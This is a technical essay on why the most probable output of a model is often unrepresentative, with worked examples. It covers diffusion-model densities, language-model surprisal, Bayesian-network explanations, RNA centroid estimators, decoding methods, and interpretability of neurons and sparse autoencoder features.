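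An image's probability density can easily depend more on how much volume its kind occupies than on how common that kind is. Suppose two kinds of image are equally common, but one occupies a region that is 1% wider in each of 4,096 dimensions. Its volume is then 1.01^4096, or about 5 × 10^17, times as large, and its density is lower by the same factor. In *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models*, Krusinga, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that the handwritten digits with the highest density were all 1s. Handwritten 1s are about as common as other digits, but they look more alike and so occupy less volume.

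Density is a poor guide to frequency. Guth and colleagues estimate that their networks' densities are off by about 0.1 decibels per dimension. That error is small compared with the spread in density between images, but over 4,096 dimensions it compounds to a factor of 10^41.

If these measurements are even roughly right, photographs have no narrow typical set, and high density alone does not make an image an outlier. Unlike a Gaussian in many dimensions, the exponential-distance distribution often produces draws near its dense center, with nearly 10% falling within a tenth of the average distance. Still, the center does not show how widely the draws are spread. Likewise, a blank or nearly blank picture shows only one end of the range, without the texture that fills most photographs.

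### Steering a diffusion model toward high density

In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) describe a sampler that generates images with unusually high densities. An ordinary random sampler removes some noise at each step and adds a little fresh noise. Theirs stops adding noise once the remaining noise falls to a chosen threshold, but keeps removing it. They also derived an equation for finding the most probable way to finish a partly generated image, but solving it would take far too much computation. Their sampler is a shortcut that finds this image only when the data are Gaussian, and then only to a close approximation. It is therefore not certain to find the mode, but it reaches much higher densities than ordinary sampling. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, they compared images from their sampler with 512 ordinary ones that started from the same partly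 generated image, and none of the ordinary ones was as dense.

They then tried larger images, including faces and churches. A high threshold gave blank images. A moderate one gave something like cartoon drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons. A low one gave blurry photographs.

This is probably because the threshold determines how much of the picture is settled before the randomness stops. After that, the sampler tends to leave out whatever the noisy image does not already determine. At a low threshold, only the finest detail is missing, so the picture looks blurred. At a moderate threshold, the outlines are settled but the textures are not, so the outlines are filled with smooth color. At a high threshold, hardly anything is settled. Fine details are like the tails in a run of the 90% coin, because each one is improbable but a normal photograph has many of them.

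Karczewski and colleagues found that blurring a photograph of a face always raised its density, and that stronger blur raised it more. They also compared density with file size after lossless PNG compression and found that smaller files had higher densities, with a correlation of 97%. But the 1,344 images in this comparison were 192 photographs at seven levels of blur, including none. Heavy blur makes files much smaller and densities much higher, so it could produce a strong correlation even if file size and density were only loosely related among ordinary photographs. Guth and colleagues provide better evidence for unaltered photographs, among which a simple measure of an image's lack of detail explained much of the variation in log density.

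The cartoons are harder to interpret than the blur. Guth and colleagues warn that this kind of training does not control the density of images unlike the training data, and cartoons are unlike photographs. The model may therefore assign them too high a density, which would fit the second view. The experiment still shows that a model can give its highest densities to images it almost never generates by ordinary sampling.

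### Comparing a text with its own baseline

For text, the main theoretical result is the theorem in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, which compares each text with its own baseline. Let l be the surprisal per token of a text of N tokens, also called its log-perplexity, and let pₙ be the distribution from which the model draws token n. The baseline is the average entropy of these distributions,

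h = (1/N) [H(p₁) + … + H(p_N)].

The theorem states that for any ε above zero, the probability that l and h differ by more than ε approaches zero as N grows.

The proof works even though each token depends on the earlier ones. The expected difference between surprisal and entropy is zero at every step, whatever came before, so the differences are uncorrelated and the variance of their average shrinks in proportion to 1/N, as it does for coin flips. The theorem assumes a fixed prompt and a minimum probability for any token the model can produce. A minimum of 10^−10, for example, caps a token's surprisal at 33 bits. The theorem does not assume that the text has the same statistics throughout. This matters because text from language models does not meet the conditions of the standard theorem, as Yang and colleagues point out.

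The paper tested this on GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, drawing each token from the 100 most probable. The table shows how far several texts are from their baselines under Llama, in standard deviations calculated from the token distributions.

| Text | Surprisal per token compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Llama's own samples | Within 2 standard deviations |
| Article from *Harper's Magazine* | Several standard deviations above |
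| Text by ChatGPT o1 Pro | Several standard deviations above |
| Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* | Several standard deviations below |

Llama's samples stayed near the baseline even when they were repetitive or ungrammatical, so agreement with the baseline does not indicate quality. The model had evidently memorized the two novels. For *Alice in Wonderland*, the average entropy was only 0.11 bits per token, and the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 99%. Even so, a random sample should depart from the book after about 100 tokens.

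The results for the article and the ChatGPT text are less certain. The baseline counted only about 100 tokens at each step, which left out the entropy of the rest. When the actual next token was outside the top 100, the researchers added it to the list, so its high surprisal still counted. Both choices make outside text look more surprising relative to its baseline. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) used the full distributions on human-written web pages. In three of four models, average surprisal and average entropy agreed closely after a long stretch of text.

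### Why matching a baseline does not make texts equally probable

The baseline h is random because it depends on the text. Suppose a model responds to a prompt with a list half the time and a poem the other half. Each token is chosen from two equally likely options in a list and from eight in a poem, so lists have 1 bit of surprisal per token and poems have 3. Both match their baselines exactly, but at 1,000 tokens any particular list is 2^2000, or about 10^602, times as probable as any particular poem. The average over all outputs is 2 bits per token, but no output is close to it. Shannon called this a mixed source.

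In this example every list is a mode. Each one is an ordinary list, and half of all outputs are lists, but it doesn't show that the model also writes poems. So when probabilities fail to concentrate, the mode may represent one kind of output well and the others not at all.

The theorem still supports part of the first view. Except when it loops, greedy prose has lower surprisal than its own baseline, so it can be recognizably different from a sample even if samples have no common level of surprisal.

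The proof applies equally to a model that generates an image one pixel at a time, because nothing in it is specific to words. A picture of gravel and a picture of a clear sky can each match its own baseline and still have very different probabilities, so the theorem is compatible with the spread that Guth and colleagues found.

### Texts of different lengths

The theorem concerns surprisal per token, but the mode is the text with the lowest total surprisal, so it tends to be short, as with the empty translations. Even if every text had exactly 1 bit of surprisal per token, a 100-token text would be 2^900 (about 10^271) times as probable as a 1,000-token text.

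The theorem also describes what happens as texts grow without limit, but real outputs stop. In their theory, Yang and colleagues handle this by treating a finished text as if an endless string of end markers followed it, each with probability 1. The markers add no surprisal or entropy, so the text's probability does not change. But as N grows, dividing by it sends both l and h to zero for any text that stops, which makes the theorem trivially true. In their measurements, they divide by the actual length instead, which gives a meaningful rate, but a short answer may end before its average has settled.

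### Recent measurements on language models

In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B to score 925 stories posted on Reddit, of about 100 to 2,500 tokens each. Surprisal per token averaged about 3.7 bits and varied less among longer stories. This is consistent with concentration within a genre, but stories of this length can't show whether the spread would eventually vanish or level off because some writers are more predictable than others. Surprisal per token also differed between genres, and was lowest for children's stories and highest for modern poetry.

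Scheibner and colleagues also found that poetry was more surprising than web pages or Wikipedia articles. In their measurements, the average surprisal per character on web pages was still falling after a model had processed about 10,000 characters, with no sign of leveling off. Over that range, web text has no fixed entropy per character for a long passage to settle at. One possible explanation is that words depend directly on others thousands of characters earlier. Another is that each text has some hidden property, such as its topic, that the model estimates more precisely with more text, which would make web text a mixed source, like the lists and poems.

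These studies scored human writing, which may behave differently from a model's output. Yang and colleagues tested text generated by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model. The gap between surprisal and baseline shrank as the outputs got longer, and the standard deviation of surprisal per token fell sharply within the first ten tokens. Surprisal per token may therefore be more concentrated in a post-trained model's samples than in human writing as a whole, at least when the samples respond to similar prompts.

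New information partway through a text can still change the baseline. In another test, Yang and colleagues gave models a task and a partial plan, followed by a message about what happened next. When the message reported an event that ruined part of the plan, the models were less certain of their next tokens than when everything had gone as expected. The effect was smaller in models with heavier post-training. An agent that runs into trouble can therefore produce text with higher surprisal per token than one whose plan works, even if both started from the same instructions.

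## Most probable explanations and the choice of what to count as one answer

The mode depends on what counts as one outcome. The examples so far have mostly counted every distinct text or image as a separate outcome, but people often want something coarser, such as the diagnosis in a medical report or the number at the end of a solution. The most probable report can contain an improbable diagnosis.

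Suppose a patient's symptoms have eleven possible explanations, each consisting of a disease and details such as how the patient caught it and how far it has spread. One explanation involves disease A and has a probability of 0.2. The other ten involve disease B and have a probability of 0.08 each. The most probable explanation involves disease A, yet the probability that the patient has disease B is 0.8.

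The most probable explanation can depend entirely on how finely someone describes each disease. If a doctor divides the explanation for disease A into ten variants with a probability of 0.02 each, the mode moves to disease B. If the doctor ignores the details of both diseases, disease B is again the mode, now with a probability of 0.8. The total probability of each disease is the same in both cases.

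### Explanations in a Bayesian network

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in Bayesian networks, which are models of how variables such as diseases, symptoms and test results depend on one another. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that directly influence it, and the product of the relevant table entries is the probability of a complete state of affairs. Once some variables are known, one can ask for several different "best" answers:

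- The most probable explanation (MPE) is the most likely combination of values for all the unknown variables.
- The MAP configuration is the most likely combination of values for a few variables of interest, after summing over the rest.
- The most probable value of a single variable comes from summing over everything else.

The names vary. As *Sum-product networks* (2020) points out, some writers call the first of these MAP and the second marginal MAP.

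All three can differ. Suppose a machine has stopped because exactly one of its parts broke, and each part can break in a different number of ways.

| Broken part | Ways it can break | Probability of each way | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | 4 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Valve | 2 | 0.175 | 0.35 |
| Sensor | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The most probable explanation is a broken sensor, but the most probable combination of working and broken parts includes a broken pump. Each part on its own is more likely to be working than broken, so choosing the most probable state of each part gives a machine with nothing wrong, which is impossible.

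Engineers who want the state of the parts often compute the MPE and ignore the variables they don't need, because the MPE is much easier to compute than the MAP configuration. *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* (2011) warns that the result is usually not the most likely state of the parts. To find the MPE, a program only has to maximize over the variables, in any convenient order. To find the MAP configuration, it has to finish summing over the unwanted variables before it maximizes over the others, because the largest sum need not contain the largest term. *MAP Complexity Results and Approximation Methods* (2013) shows that even an approximate answer cannot be guaranteed, including in some very restricted networks.

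The MPE can also include too much. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (2021) gives the example of a small lung disease network whose MPE specifies whether the patient has visited Asia and what an X-ray would show, although neither seems to help explain the evidence. Searching for the most probable partial explanation doesn't fix this, because removing a detail never lowers an explanation's probability. The search would end with an empty explanation, which has a probability of 1.

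*Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (Yuan, 2014) therefore scores a partial explanation by how many times more probable the evidence is if the explanation is true than if it is false. An irrelevant detail doesn't raise this ratio, so the method tends to leave it out. In the lung disease network, it also leaves out smoking, which is a probable cause of shortness of breath but not the most relevant one.

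### When the mode is the best single answer

Which summary to use depends on what mistakes cost. Let L(θ, y) be the cost of answering y when the truth is θ, with no cost for a correct answer. The best answer is the one with the lowest expected cost,

Σ p(θ) L(θ, y),

where the sum runs over every possible truth θ. If every wrong answer costs 1, this sum is the probability that y is wrong, or 1 − p(y), and the mode is the best answer.

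If some mistakes are worse than others, the mode can be a bad choice. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 34%, 33% and 33%. The last two are nearly the same, so confusing them gives a loss of 0.1, while confusing either with the first gives a loss of 1. The expected loss is 0.66 for the mode and about 0.37 for either of the others. Whenever mistakes have unequal losses, we can construct a case like this by making the probabilities nearly equal. So the mode is the best choice for every distribution only if all mistakes are equally bad.

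The most probable answer can still be best in some cases. If the loss behaves like a distance, any answer with a probability of at least one half is a best answer, whichever distance is used. This fits the third view, because a distribution with at most 1 bit of entropy always has such an answer.

Other costs lead to other summaries:

| Cost of a mistake | Best single answer |
|---|---|
| The same for every wrong full explanation | The most probable full explanation |
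| The same for every wrong disease, with no cost for wrong details | The most probable disease |
| The number of positions that are wrong | The most probable value at each position |
| The distance from the true number | The median |
| The square of that distance | The mean |

The first two rows repeat the disease example. Deciding what counts as one answer means deciding which differences not to count as errors. Aboulalaâ argues that maximum probability is the wrong objective for text because it treats every difference as a complete failure, and almost any two texts differ somewhere.

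### Centroid estimators and RNA folding

In 2008 Carvalho and Lawrence proposed using the third row of the table for biology problems whose answers are long strings of zeros and ones, and called the result the centroid estimator. *Fighting against uncertainty* (Hamada, 2013) presents their example, in which the mode is about as far from the rest of the distribution as possible.

In one distribution over strings of 997 binary digits, the string of all ones has probability 0.002, while the string of all zeros and each of the 997 strings with a single one have probability 0.001. The mode is all ones, but strings with at most a single one hold 99.8% of the probability. The chance of a one at any position is only 0.003, so the centroid is all zeros. On average, the centroid differs from a string drawn from this distribution at about 3 positions, and the mode differs at about 994.

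The example is artificial, but biologists face similar problems. An RNA molecule is a chain of nucleotides that folds as some of them pair with others. A list of these pairs is called a secondary structure. According to statistical physics, the probability of a structure is proportional to e^(−E/RT), where E is its free energy, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. The structure with the lowest energy is therefore the mode, and for many years programs reported only that one.

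A formula that Hamada quotes gives about 7 × 10^38 possible structures for an RNA chain of 100 letters, which is an overestimate because the formula allows any two letters to pair. Hamada gives the probability of the lowest-energy structure as 8 × 10^−6 for one telomerase RNA and 4 × 10^−23 for one ribosomal RNA.

As with coin flips, such rarity alone doesn't make the mode a poor summary. Comparisons with known structures give better evidence. *Computing the Partition Function for Kinetically Trapped RNA Secondary Structures* reports that structures chosen for the highest expected accuracy in their individual pairs are closer to the real ones than structures chosen for the lowest energy. This works because many plausible structures share most of their pairs, so a particular pair can have a probability near 1 even when no complete structure has a probability above one in a million.

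To find the centroid, a program adds up the probabilities of all the structures that contain a given pair and keeps the pair if the total exceeds one half. The probabilities of any two pairs it keeps add up to more than 1, so the two must occur together in at least one structure and are therefore compatible. Hamada and colleagues generalized the rule by giving a correct pair γ times the credit of a correctly omitted one. The threshold then becomes 1/(γ + 1), and a higher γ finds more real pairs but also more false ones. Hamada describes similar gains in aligning related DNA sequences, where a centroid method made far fewer false matches and lost only a few correct ones.

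A centroid can also fail, as in the machine example, where it is the impossible machine with no broken part. *Generalized Centroid Estimators in Bioinformatics* warns that if a molecule has two mutually exclusive groups of structures, the centroid may be a "chimeric" structure with a high energy. The suggested remedy is to cluster the structures and compute a centroid for each cluster. However, no summary can correct a faulty energy model. Transfer RNAs have a well-known cloverleaf shape, but Hamada shows one for which the cloverleaf was not in the top-ranked cluster.

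*Bayesian Centroid Estimation for Motif Discovery* compares the centroid to a median and recommends choosing the loss function before the summary. If the answer is only an intermediate step, Hamada recommends not choosing one. For instance, biologists usually infer a family tree of species from a single alignment of the species' DNA sequences. Hamada cites a study in which alignments from five widely used programs led to different trees. Ideally, biologists would sum over all possible alignments and choose only the tree.

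### Many strings, one meaning

Language models assign probabilities to strings, but users usually care about what a string means. The probability of the most likely meaning can be split among many wordings, as it is among the ten explanations for disease B, while a less likely meaning has one standard wording.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, found this problem in multiple-choice tests. They scored each option by the probability of its text after the question. In one example, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may correctly give most of its probability to "Bathtub", which isn't an option, and leave little for the correct option, "Whirlpool bath". Similarly, GPT-3 correctly scored "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America,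 but scored "Canada" higher when the researchers wrote the correct option as "U.S. of A."

Their correction divides each option's probability after the question by its probability after a generic lead-in such as "the answer is:". Suppose "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.000001 after the lead-in, while "Puddle" has 0.01 and 0.001. "Puddle" is more probable after the question, but "Whirlpool bath" has the higher corrected score, 1,000 compared with 10. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the largest GPT-3 model.

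| Test | Highest probability | Highest average log probability per token | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The correction helped on most of the tests in the paper, but this doesn't show that competition between wordings caused the errors. The correction never adds up the probabilities of "Bathtub", "A bathtub" and "Whirlpool bath". It also lowers the score of any common answer, whether or not that answer has synonyms.

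*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) gives an upper bound on how much the competition could matter. If the options together have probability P, other wordings can have at most 1 − P. Other wordings can't change the model's choice if 1 − P is less than the gap between the top two options. For example, if "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "Puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "Puddle", its total would be 0.45, which is still less than 0.55.

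They found that listing the options in the prompt, with two worked examples, nearly removed the problem for models trained to follow instructions, leaving at most 5% of questions where competition could have changed the choice. But for two base models, GPT-3 Curie and OPT 30B, listing the options made the answers substantially less accurate, even though it put far more probability on the options. For the models that benefited from seeing the options, the 2021 correction generally lowered accuracy. So wording can hide what a model would answer, but it explains fewer errors than the bathtub example suggests.

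### Voting and semantic entropy

For open-ended questions, nobody can list every wording of every answer. Sampling makes such a list unnecessary because each sample counts toward its meaning, however it is worded.

Self-consistency applies this to problems that a model solves in writing. The user samples several solutions and takes the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. The final answer corresponds to the disease in the disease example, and the reasoning corresponds to the detail. If the model's solutions had the same probabilities as the eleven explanations, the most probable solution would end with answer A, but a vote among eleven samples would give B a majority about 99% of the time.

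Voting finds the answer that the model gives most often, which may be wrong. If 60% of a model's solutions end in the same wrong answer, sampling more solutions makes that answer more certain to win. The result also depends on the sampling method. Yang, Sun and Ma found in 2026 that sampling that favors the most probable solutions can make voting less accurate.

The whole distribution over meanings is useful as well. Semantic entropy, a method from Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, measures how uncertain a model is about what to say, as distinct from how to say it:

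1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that have the same meaning. A second model can do this by judging whether each of two answers implies the other.
3. Estimate the probability of each group by adding up the probabilities of its members, or by counting them.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups.

The eleven explanations have an entropy of 3.38 bits, but the two diseases have only 0.72. Merging outcomes never increases the entropy and never lowers the probability of the mode, so a model can spread its probability over many wordings while putting nearly all of it on one answer. The weak point is the grouping, whose estimates Wiegreffe and colleagues call noisy. They note that Kuhn and colleagues used these estimates only to measure uncertainty, not to choose better answers. Some answers also overlap in meaning without being equivalent, and someone has to decide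 whether "Paris" and "Paris, probably" count as the same.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

A translation or a summary has no short final answer to vote on, and two good versions may share most of their content without meaning exactly the same thing. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which Eikema and Aziz recommended for translation, replaces the yes-or-no question of whether two texts match with a measure of similarity, u:

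1. Draw M samples from the model.
2. Treat each sample as a candidate answer.
3. Compare each candidate y with every sample and compute its average similarity, (1/M) [u(y, y₁) + … + u(y, y_M)].
4. Return the candidate with the highest average.

Suppose a model produces five translations. Three are differently worded versions of one reading, with a similarity of 0.7 to one another. The other two are identical and give a different reading, with a similarity of 0.1 to the first three. The repeated string is the most common, but its average similarity to all five is (1 + 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/5 = 0.46. Each of the three versions averages (1 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1)/5 = 0.52, so the method, which picks the highest average, returns one of them. An empty translation would have almost no similarity to any non-empty one, so the method would not pick it even if it were the most probable string.

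The similarity measure u determines what the method finds. If u is 1 for identical strings and 0 otherwise, the method returns the most common string, which approaches the mode as the number of samples grows. If u is 1 whenever the final answers agree, the method becomes self-consistency. If u counts the matching positions in strings of zeros and ones, the method returns the centroid, provided the centroid is among the candidates. A poor similarity measure will therefore lead to a poor choice, even with unlimited samples from a perfect model.

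Speech researchers were using this idea by 2000, before neural language models, and *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) returns to it. The steps above can only return a text that the model has already produced. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) addresses this limitation. If the answers have a suitable structure, a program can often compute the best answer directly. For example, if three samples give the numbers 9, 10 and 14, and the loss is the squared error, the best answer is 11, which is not among the samples. In the paper's experiments, answers computed this way beat both the usual decoding methods and minimum Bayes risk over raw text, and for many structures the computation grows only in proportion to the number of samples.

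This again risks producing a chimera. If half the samples are 0 and half are 100, the answer with the lowest expected squared error is 50. Restricting the choice to actual samples avoids this problem, but the chosen sample still represents only one of the two groups.

### How a change of coordinates moves the mode

For continuous quantities, the most probable value depends on the choice of coordinates, just as the most probable disease depended on the choice of categories. Let Z be a draw from a standard Gaussian and let X = e^Z, so that X is log-normal. Z and X carry the same information, as do a sound's level in decibels and its intensity.

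The density of Z is highest at 0, where X is 1. The density of X is the density of Z at log x, divided by x, because the exponential function squeezes together values of Z below 0, which raises the density there, and spreads out values above 0, which lowers it. The density of X is therefore 0.40 at 1 and peaks at 0.66, where X is e^(−1), or about 0.37. The mode is 0.37 if we record X, but 1 if we record log X and convert its mode back. The median is 1 either way, because half the draws fall below it on both scales.

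The typical set also has this problem. For example, the mode of 1,000 independent log-normal numbers, in the original coordinates, has every number at 0.37. Its surprisal is 0.42 nats per number, while the average for random draws is the entropy, 1.42. The standard deviation for random draws is about 0.039 nats per number, so the mode's surprisal is 26 standard deviations below the average, and the mode is far outside the typical set.

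If we take the logarithm of every number, every coordinate of the same point becomes −1. Its surprisal is then 1.42 nats per number, equal to the entropy, so the point now passes the test for typicality. But no random draw would look like it, because the average of 1,000 randomly drawn logarithms is 0, give or take 0.03, and this point's average is −1.

*The typical set and its relevance to Bayesian computation*, a post on the forum for the statistics software Stan, explains that modes, entropies and typical sets defined by density change with the coordinates, whereas probabilities and expected values do not. The post therefore recommends describing concentration of measure through expected values. One such value is the average logarithm, which identifies the strange point in either coordinate system as long as one computes the same quantity in both.

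### Why perfect densities cannot identify anomalies

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, used this to object to the tests for unfamiliar images described in the second view. They start from the principle that, with unlimited data, whether something counts as an anomaly should not depend on which of two equivalent representations one uses. A photograph is still the same if a program rewrites its pixels in a form from which it can recover them exactly. Tests based on density violate this principle even if the model's density is exactly right.

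Under mild conditions, one can transform any continuous distribution into a uniform one over a cube without losing information. Every point then has the same density and a surprisal equal to the entropy, so neither a test for low density nor the typicality test can flag any point. Another transformation can give each point almost any chosen density, so it can reverse the original ranking of points by density.

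Fixing the distribution, for example by requiring the transformed data to follow a standard Gaussian, would not solve this. Le Lan and Dinh prove that in two or more dimensions, for any two chosen points, some transformation swaps their densities while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Similarly, turning a small disk within a uniformly covered sheet moves individual points but leaves the sheet looking the same.

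The paper also gives an example in ordinary pixel colors. Nearly all the pixels are close to black, about 1 in 1,000 are white, and 1 in 10,000 are a particular dark gray. (The paper prints a white share of 1001^−3, but its densities require 1/1001.) The black pixels are spread over a volume of color space 1,000 times as large as the white pixels are, so black and white have the same density. Both kinds of test therefore flag only the gray pixels, although a person would pick out the white ones. This example is less persuasive than the proofs, because the gray pixels are the rarest.

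One could also reject the principle. Pixel brightness is not an arbitrary choice, since small changes in it usually look small to people, and nobody would store photographs in the contrived coordinates that the proofs use. But then the test's success depends on both the density and an assumption about which coordinates suit the task. Le Lan and Dinh accept such assumptions and ask researchers to state them. One way to state them is to divide the density by a second density that describes what anomalies might look like. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Using the plain density amounts to assuming that anomalies are spread evenly over the coordinates in use.

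Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath assume that CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers have no images in common. Le Lan and Dinh are wary of this assumption because adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to either set would make every image possible, though most such images would still never turn up in practice.

Text is discrete, so it has no continuous coordinates to rescale, and renaming its possible outcomes does not change their probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh point out that the division into outcomes is still a choice, for example in how a program breaks text into tokens. In many models, the same word can be written as one token or as several shorter ones, so the probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell it. The most probable token sequence therefore need not spell the most probable string.

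## Whether the argument carries over to inputs that most activate a neuron

A neuron in a neural network computes a number, its activation, from the network's input. To learn what a neuron responds to, researchers often look at the images or sentences that activate it most. These inputs maximize a score rather than a probability. Activations don't add up to 1 over all inputs, and a high activation doesn't show whether an input is common or rare, so the typical-set theorem doesn't apply directly to these inputs.

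The inputs that most activate a neuron can be unrepresentative for two other reasons. An image that a program has optimized to activate the neuron can be unlike anything the network receives in use. Real examples avoid that problem, but the top ten out of ten million are only the most extreme millionth of the data.

Suppose that inputs are draws from a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions and that a neuron measures how far each one lies in a fixed direction. Its activations follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the top ten of ten million draws have activations above about 4.75. An input of ordinary length, 31.6, that points exactly in the neuron's direction has an activation of 31.6, which a random draw would reach about once in 10^219 tries. This input still passes the typical-set test, because the density depends only on distance from the center and is therefore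 the same as for an ordinary draw, even though the neuron would practically never receive anything like it.

The top ten real draws are ordinary in every direction except the neuron's, which accounts for only about 2% of their squared length. Someone looking at them has to work out which 2% activates the neuron.

Looking only at the inputs that most activate a neuron can also hide part of what it responds to. Suppose 10,000 inputs activate a neuron. Half show cats, with an average activation of 6, and half show cars, with an average of 5. Each group has a standard deviation of 1. On average, only about one in forty of the top ten inputs would show a car, and more than three quarters of the time none of the ten would.

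### Making an image by gradient ascent

Feature visualization creates an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron:

1. Start with random noise.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on the activation.
3. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation.
4. Repeat many times.

The result usually looks like noise to a person, so researchers add priors, which are preferences for images that look more natural. A penalty on differences between neighboring pixels makes the image smoother. Shifting or rotating the image slightly before each step favors patterns that still activate the neuron after such changes. Researchers can also search only among images that a separate generator network can produce. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to 2009 and describes a long series of refinements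 that made the images more visually appealing. A recognizable picture therefore reflects the researchers' choice of prior as well as the neuron.

Priors also bring back the problem with modes. Suppose the prior is a penalty of λ times the surprisal of the image x, where p(x) is the density of natural images and f(x) is the activation. The program then maximizes f(x) + λ log p(x), and the result is the mode of a distribution proportional to

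p(x) × e^(f(x)/λ).

This is the formula for a post-trained model, with activation in place of reward. In the Gaussian example, a λ of 0.2 gives an optimized input with an activation of 5 and a length of 5. Random draws from the same distribution also have activations of about 5, but their length is about 32 because they vary in all the other directions. So even with a perfect prior, optimization would produce an image without the incidental detail of real images, much as the densest images from diffusion models lacked texture.

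### Early tests on image classifiers

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such images help people predict activations. The study used feature maps from Inception V1, an image classifier from the mid-2010s. Each feature map is the result of applying one pattern detector across the whole image. Participants saw images that activated a feature map very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more.

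Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimized images as a guide and 92% of the time with real photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs. When they saw only a single strongly activating image, they were right 65% of the time with an optimized image and 73% with a photograph. Experts did no better than lay people, and results were only slightly better for feature maps the researchers had picked as easy to interpret.

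Optimized images clearly carry some information. But the experiment made the task as easy as possible by taking the new photographs from those with the highest and lowest activations, so it doesn't show whether people could predict intermediate activations. Borowski and colleagues mention the criticism that optimized images may leave out features that produce, say, 70% of the maximum activation.

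Geirhos and colleagues asked whether a network processes an optimized image the same way as a photograph. They studied the last layer of Inception V1, where each unit stands for a known class, such as cats. At every earlier layer, they measured the similarity between the activation patterns for two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a photograph and the optimized image for its class. In the first two thirds of the network, a photograph of a cat was about as similar to the optimized image of a cat as to a photograph of an airplane or a pizza. The photograph and the optimized image became more similar only in the last third.

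Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the optimized images do not explain how the network processes photographs. They accept that an optimized image could differ from a photograph in low-level details such as edges, but they would expect the network to respond similarly to both in its middle layers, which respond to parts of objects. One weakness is that their measure counts every unit in a layer equally. If only a few units matter for recognizing cats, the two images could activate those units similarly and still have a low overall similarity. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can change what its optimized images show while barely affecting how it handles photographs.

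### What a maximum can reveal about a function

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on the method. If you know a function's highest and lowest values and which inputs produce them, you can guess the midpoint of those values for any other input and never be wrong by more than half the range. For general functions, including neural networks, no prediction rule based on this information can guarantee a smaller error. No rule is even guaranteed to tell whether a value is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

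Knowing that the function is very simple hardly helps. For example, two neurons could take inputs a and b between 0 and 1, with one computing 0.9a + 0.1b and the other 0.1a + 0.9b. Both have a maximum of 1 when a and b are 1, and a minimum of 0 when both are 0, so the extremes cannot distinguish the neuron that responds mainly to a from the one that responds mainly to b. A single well-chosen example from in between would distinguish them. When a is 1 and b is 0, the first neuron gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

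The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees. Real neurons may be much more regular than the functions in the proof, and people predicted activations far better than chance in the 2020 experiment. But the theorem shows that this success depends on facts about real networks and images that the maximum alone doesn't provide. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimized images to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always looking at real examples as well.

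### One neuron, several apparent meanings

Gradient ascent is awkward for text because a word cannot change by a small amount, so researchers studying language models usually search a collection of text for the examples that most activate a neuron. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that what kind of sentence turns up can depend on the collection. They looked at neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. In questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated it were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

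The same thing happened with other neurons. The researchers looked at the top ten sentences for 25 neurons in four datasets, with a separate list for each dataset. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the lists, compared with 14% of lists of random sentences. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the datasets.

They also tried random directions, which combine all the neurons with arbitrary weights, and found patterns in 82% of those lists. A clear theme among the top examples is therefore poor evidence that the network uses a neuron to represent that theme. BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the sentences farthest out in almost any direction tend to be neighbors and have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the sentences farthest out differ between datasets.

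The annotators knew which dataset each list came from, but not whether its sentences were top examples or random ones. The sample was also small, but the difference between top examples and random sentences was large. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets, which would catch a false pattern that comes from only one.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They tried to separate such mixtures with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of features. If x is the list of neuron activations for one token, the autoencoder approximates it as

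x ≈ b + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + …

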